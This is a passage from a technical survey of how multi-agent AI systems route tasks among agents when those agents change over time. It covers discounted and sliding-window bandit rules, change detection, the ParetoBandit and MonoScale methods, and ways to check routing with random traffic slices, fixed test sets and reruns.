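recent average = (sum over agent i's successes of γ^age) / N_i

score_i = recent average + 2 × √(ξ × ln n / N_i)

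Here age is the number of tasks the whole system has handled since that result, n is the sum of N_i over all agents, and ξ is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. Sliding-window UCB instead counts only results from the last τ tasks and weights them equally.

In both versions, an agent's past results lose weight while it is idle. With γ at 0.997, a result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 tasks and 5% after 1,000. If an idle agent starts with the equivalent of 20 trials, it has the equivalent of about one left after 1,000 tasks. Its recent average stays the same, but its bonus is about 4.5 times as large, so the router is much more likely to try it again. In AgentNet and MetaCogAgent, an idle agent's results do not lose weight.

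In the simulation with three options, both rules wasted much less time than standard UCB after each change. In another simulation, one option's success rate cycled smoothly between 10% and 90% while the other's stayed at 50%. Both rules followed the cycle, unlike standard UCB.

The right rate of forgetting depends on how often agents change. For results between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of

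τ = 2 × √(T × ln T / number of changes)

For 100,000 tasks with four changes, this gives about 1,070 tasks. The operator has to know the number of changes in advance, and overestimating it loses many answers. By the Lai and Robbins formula, a router that in effect started afresh every 1,000 tasks would need about 45 probes of A in each stretch when the success rates are 70% and 90%. It would lose about 900 answers per 100,000 tasks, compared with 15 for a router that never forgets. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth in worst-case regret, even if the options change at most once. Shortening the window removes misleading results but also discards useful ones.

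### Detecting changes and resetting profiles

A system can instead keep its full record until there is evidence that an agent has changed. Guan and colleagues prove that if LinUCB restarts at each of M changes, its regret bound grows in proportion to √(M + 1), so the bound is twice as large with three changes as with none. Their proof assumes that the times of the changes are known. When they are unknown, Guan and colleagues suggest change detection, windows or discounting.

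A simple detector counts failures in batches of 50 tasks. If B normally succeeds 90% of the time, 0.3% of batches will have 12 or more failures. If its success rate drops to 60%, more than 99% of batches will. At 1,000 tasks a day, an alarm set at 12 failures would catch the drop within about two hours and give a false alarm about once every two weeks.

The detector has no results to count for an idle agent unless the system deliberately sends that agent some tasks. Sending A 1% of those 1,000 daily tasks would supply a batch of 50 every five days. The alarm also has to detect improvement as well as decline, because the router would otherwise miss an improvement in A.

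A system can store a version number with every result, covering the agent's prompt, tools and exact model, and reset the agent's profile when any of them changes. A family name such as "opus" is not exact enough. The system should then not need statistical detection to notice a developer's edits, but it still needs a detector for changes that a model's provider makes without notice.

Clearing the whole record after every small edit would leave a frequently edited agent permanently unproven. A compromise is to keep the old success rate but count it as only a few trials. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) uses this kind of scaling to start a router from historical data. Suppose A has 630 successes from 900 questions, and its new version then succeeds on 19 of 20.

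| Treatment of the old record | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 71% |
| Count it as ten trials | 87% |
| Discard it | 95% |

In FlyRoute, a reset would also restore exploration. An agent with 630 successes could reach the probe threshold again if its store were cut back to the five seed examples.

### Routers tested with changing models

ParetoBandit is a LinUCB router with discounting, an extra bonus for idle models and a limit on average spending per request. Taberner-Miller tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which have very different prices. The tests replayed 1,824 benchmark prompts with stored scores from a model judge, in 20 runs with different random seeds.

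One test lowered Mistral's scores by about 18% for the middle third of the prompts, without changing its price. At a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share from 71% to 50%. When Mistral's quality returned to normal, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality reached 97.5% of its original level. This fits the expected asymmetry, because the router had less new evidence about Mistral after moving work away from it. The budget also affected how quickly average quality recovered. Recovery was complete by the end of the test with a loose budget or none, but still under way with tighter budgets.

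Another test added a new model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. The router first sent it 20 requests regardless of its score, then treated it like the others. When the new model was good and cheap, it gained a lasting share of the work within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, across four budget levels. That share ranged from about 4% to 10%, depending on the budget. When the new model was bad but cheap, the router dropped it in every run.

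Forgetting also increased spending, because when evidence about an expensive model fades, the model's uncertainty bonus grows and the router tries it again. At the tightest budget, under normal prices, a version with forgetting but no spending control spent 2.62 times its target, compared with 1.07 times for a version that never forgot. Taberner-Miller also notes that tuning a router for a single objective typically selects no forgetting. A developer who tunes on data in which no model changes will therefore tend to turn off the feature that handles change.

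Guan and colleagues found that over a long series of tasks, their router, Symphony-Coord, improved if it kept learning and got worse if it stopped. Updating it only once every ten tasks reduced accuracy slightly, and accuracy fell gradually with longer delays. A system that briefly delays updates to wait for its quality gate may therefore lose little accuracy.

### MonoScale: tests made for each new agent

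Forced trials on ordinary requests can miss a new agent's speciality or expose users to its failures. *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the router practice with each new agent before that agent receives users' tasks. The router splits a task into steps, assigns the steps to agents and combines their answers.

They found that adding agents without such practice can make a system worse, even when every agent works properly. On GAIA, the score of a system with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router fell from 55.8% with five agents to 49.1% with ten. With Gemini-3-Pro as the router, the score fell from 65.5% with five agents to 52.7% with seven, then partly recovered to 57.6% with ten.

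MonoScale adds an agent in five steps.

1. A language model reads the new agent's description and those of the existing agents, then proposes tasks that should expose the newcomer's strengths, limits and likely failures.
2. The system attempts each task, and a validator keeps only tasks with a definite answer that test the newcomer usefully. About 50 remain.
3. The router tries each of these tasks four times. The system discards tasks that fail all four times, since they may be impossible.
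4. A language model turns the successes into rules about when to use the agent and the failures into rules about when to avoid it. It rejects rules that conflict irreconcilably with the router's existing ones.
5. The system chooses among several versions of the router's written memory. One option is always a version that bans the new agent, and the system rejects any version that would change the router's behaviour too much.

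With Qwen3-30B as the router, accuracy on GAIA rose from 44.8% with three agents to 55.2% with ten. Without the practice and memory, it fell to 42.4%. On multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 19.9%, and then to 23.4% after the researchers added ten more agents. On GAIA, accuracy dipped by two questions out of 165 at six agents, mainly because the router split tasks into more steps and ran out of permitted tool calls.

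Rules drawn from failures seem to matter most in a large pool. The table gives accuracy on GAIA with parts of the method removed.

| Version | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.3% | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| No rules from failures | 45.5% | 50.9% | 40.0% |
| Generic practice tasks | 50.9% | 49.7% | 48.5% |

With ten agents, leaving out the failures led to 25 fewer correct answers, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The advantage of custom tasks over generic ones is less certain, because custom tasks led to 11 more correct answers with ten agents but fewer with five or seven.

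The method also coped with faulty agents whose descriptions looked sound. In one test, four of the ten agents had defects, including a self-described elite programmer whose tools always returned errors. Accuracy held steady with MonoScale but fell sharply in a system that used Gemini-3-Pro as the router without practice. Practice with each new agent cost about $19.50 and took 10 to 15 minutes.

Shao and colleagues prove that expected performance never falls when MonoScale adds an agent, under two conditions:

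- Adding the agent does not change the results of any plan that leaves it out, and users' tasks stay the same.
- The router can return to its old behaviour by obeying the ban on the new agent.

The version with the ban performs exactly as well as the old system, and the method picks the best available version, so the result is at least as good as the old system.

In experiments, both conditions held approximately. The same plans answered 19 of 100 questions correctly before an expansion and 21 after it, and the router never used a banned agent. However, the proof also assumes that the method compares the versions' true performance on users' tasks. The real system estimates that performance from a few dozen practice tasks, chosen to over-represent the new agent, so it could still choose a worse version.

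The guarantee also does not cover changes to existing agents, which the researchers did not test. If someone edits agent B, banning it does not restore the old system, because the old system used the previous version of B. An operator could instead register the edited version as a new agent and keep the previous one running until the practice tasks are complete. Banning the new agent would then restore the old system, as the proof requires.

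### Testing with a random slice of traffic

The methods above can still fail, and the loop's own records may not reveal it. The most direct independent check is to assign a small fraction of tasks to agents at random, ignoring the profiles. Each agent then gets a fair sample of users' tasks. To distinguish success rates p and q, each agent needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

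trials. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 0.7 and 0.9, this is 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 trials per agent.

If a system handles 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% slice contains 100 tasks, which gives each of five agents 20 trials a day.

| Success rates to distinguish | Trials per agent | Time at 20 trials a day |
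|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 60 | 3 days |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 10 days |
| 85% and 90% | 680 | 5 weeks |

If one agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the other four on 70%, the slice costs users about 16 good answers a day.

These figures are for one comparison between two agents chosen in advance. Comparing all ten pairs of five agents, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, raises the first figure from 60 trials to about 100. Testing each kind of task separately takes longer. With 20 equally common kinds, each agent gets one trial of each kind a day, so 60 trials of each kind take two months.

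A random slice therefore misses rare skills, small or brief changes, and any risky tasks the operator leaves out. It also inherits the quality gate's errors.

### Fixed tasks with known answers

A fixed set of tasks with known answers avoids the gate. Every agent answers the same questions, and a program or a person checks the answers against the correct ones. The set can include rare skills such as backup repair, and the operator can run it as soon as an agent's version changes, without waiting for traffic. Running it weekly can also catch unannounced changes if they are large. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 trials of each version if the trials are independent, though using the same questions both times can reduce that number.

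The test set becomes less useful as users' questions change. Agents with memories may also store the test questions and answers, so the test should run with memory updates switched off. Many kinds of work, such as design advice, have no single correct answer to check against.

The same tasks can test the router, especially if they include reworded versions. When Bao and colleagues reworded prompts, OrcaRouter chose a different model 16.7% of the time, largely because the leading models had very similar scores. Favouring the model with the better average on the training data in close cases cut this rate to 2.4%, but lowered the benchmark score by about 0.86 points. In a system that learns from its own routing, such a rule would also favour whichever agent already had the better record.

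### Rerunning the whole loop

An operator can test whether early luck decided the outcome by running copies of the loop with different random seeds, task orders or starting examples. If every copy has the same agents but different ones end up with most of the work, the routing shares reflect history as well as skill.

A few reruns may not reveal that a worse agent can take over. In the earlier urn example with strong feedback and five starting successes each, the worse agent took over in 25% of runs. The chance that five reruns would all favour the better agent is therefore 24% (0.75^5). With ten reruns, it falls to about 6%.

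The operator should compare routing shares as well as accuracy across runs. For example, Bao and colleagues report that their Thompson sampling router's most-used model had a 72.8% share, but this is an average over three seeds, so it does not show whether the same model was used most each time.

A rerun may send a task to a different agent than the original router did, so it needs that agent's result for the task. Taberner-Miller ran every model on every prompt once and stored the scores, so each simulated run took almost no compute. Stored scores do not work for agents that learn from practice, because their answers depend on the tasks they have already received. Reruns also miss any error that affects every run in the same way. For example, if a gate is lenient with one agent, all ten runs could select the same wrong agent.

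### Comparing routing share with measured skill

The random slice or the fixed tasks provide a measure of skill that the operator can compare with routing shares. A low correlation between the two is not in itself a fault, since ideally the best agent may get all the work and the second-best none. A more useful figure is the estimated loss on each kind of task:

loss per task = sum over agents of s_i × (best measured skill − measured skill of i)

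If A receives 90% of database questions and has a measured skill of 70%, while B receives 10% and has a measured skill of 90%, the system loses 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 good answers per 100 questions, compared with sending them all to B.

Chance alone can produce an apparent loss. If five agents all succeed on 80% of tasks and each has 20 trials, the best score will typically be about 90%. The operator should test the top-scoring agent again on new tasks before giving it the work.

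The formula also ignores price, speed and capacity, any of which can justify using a weaker agent. It measures only present skill, so when agents learn from practice, it can make the router's original choice seem right.
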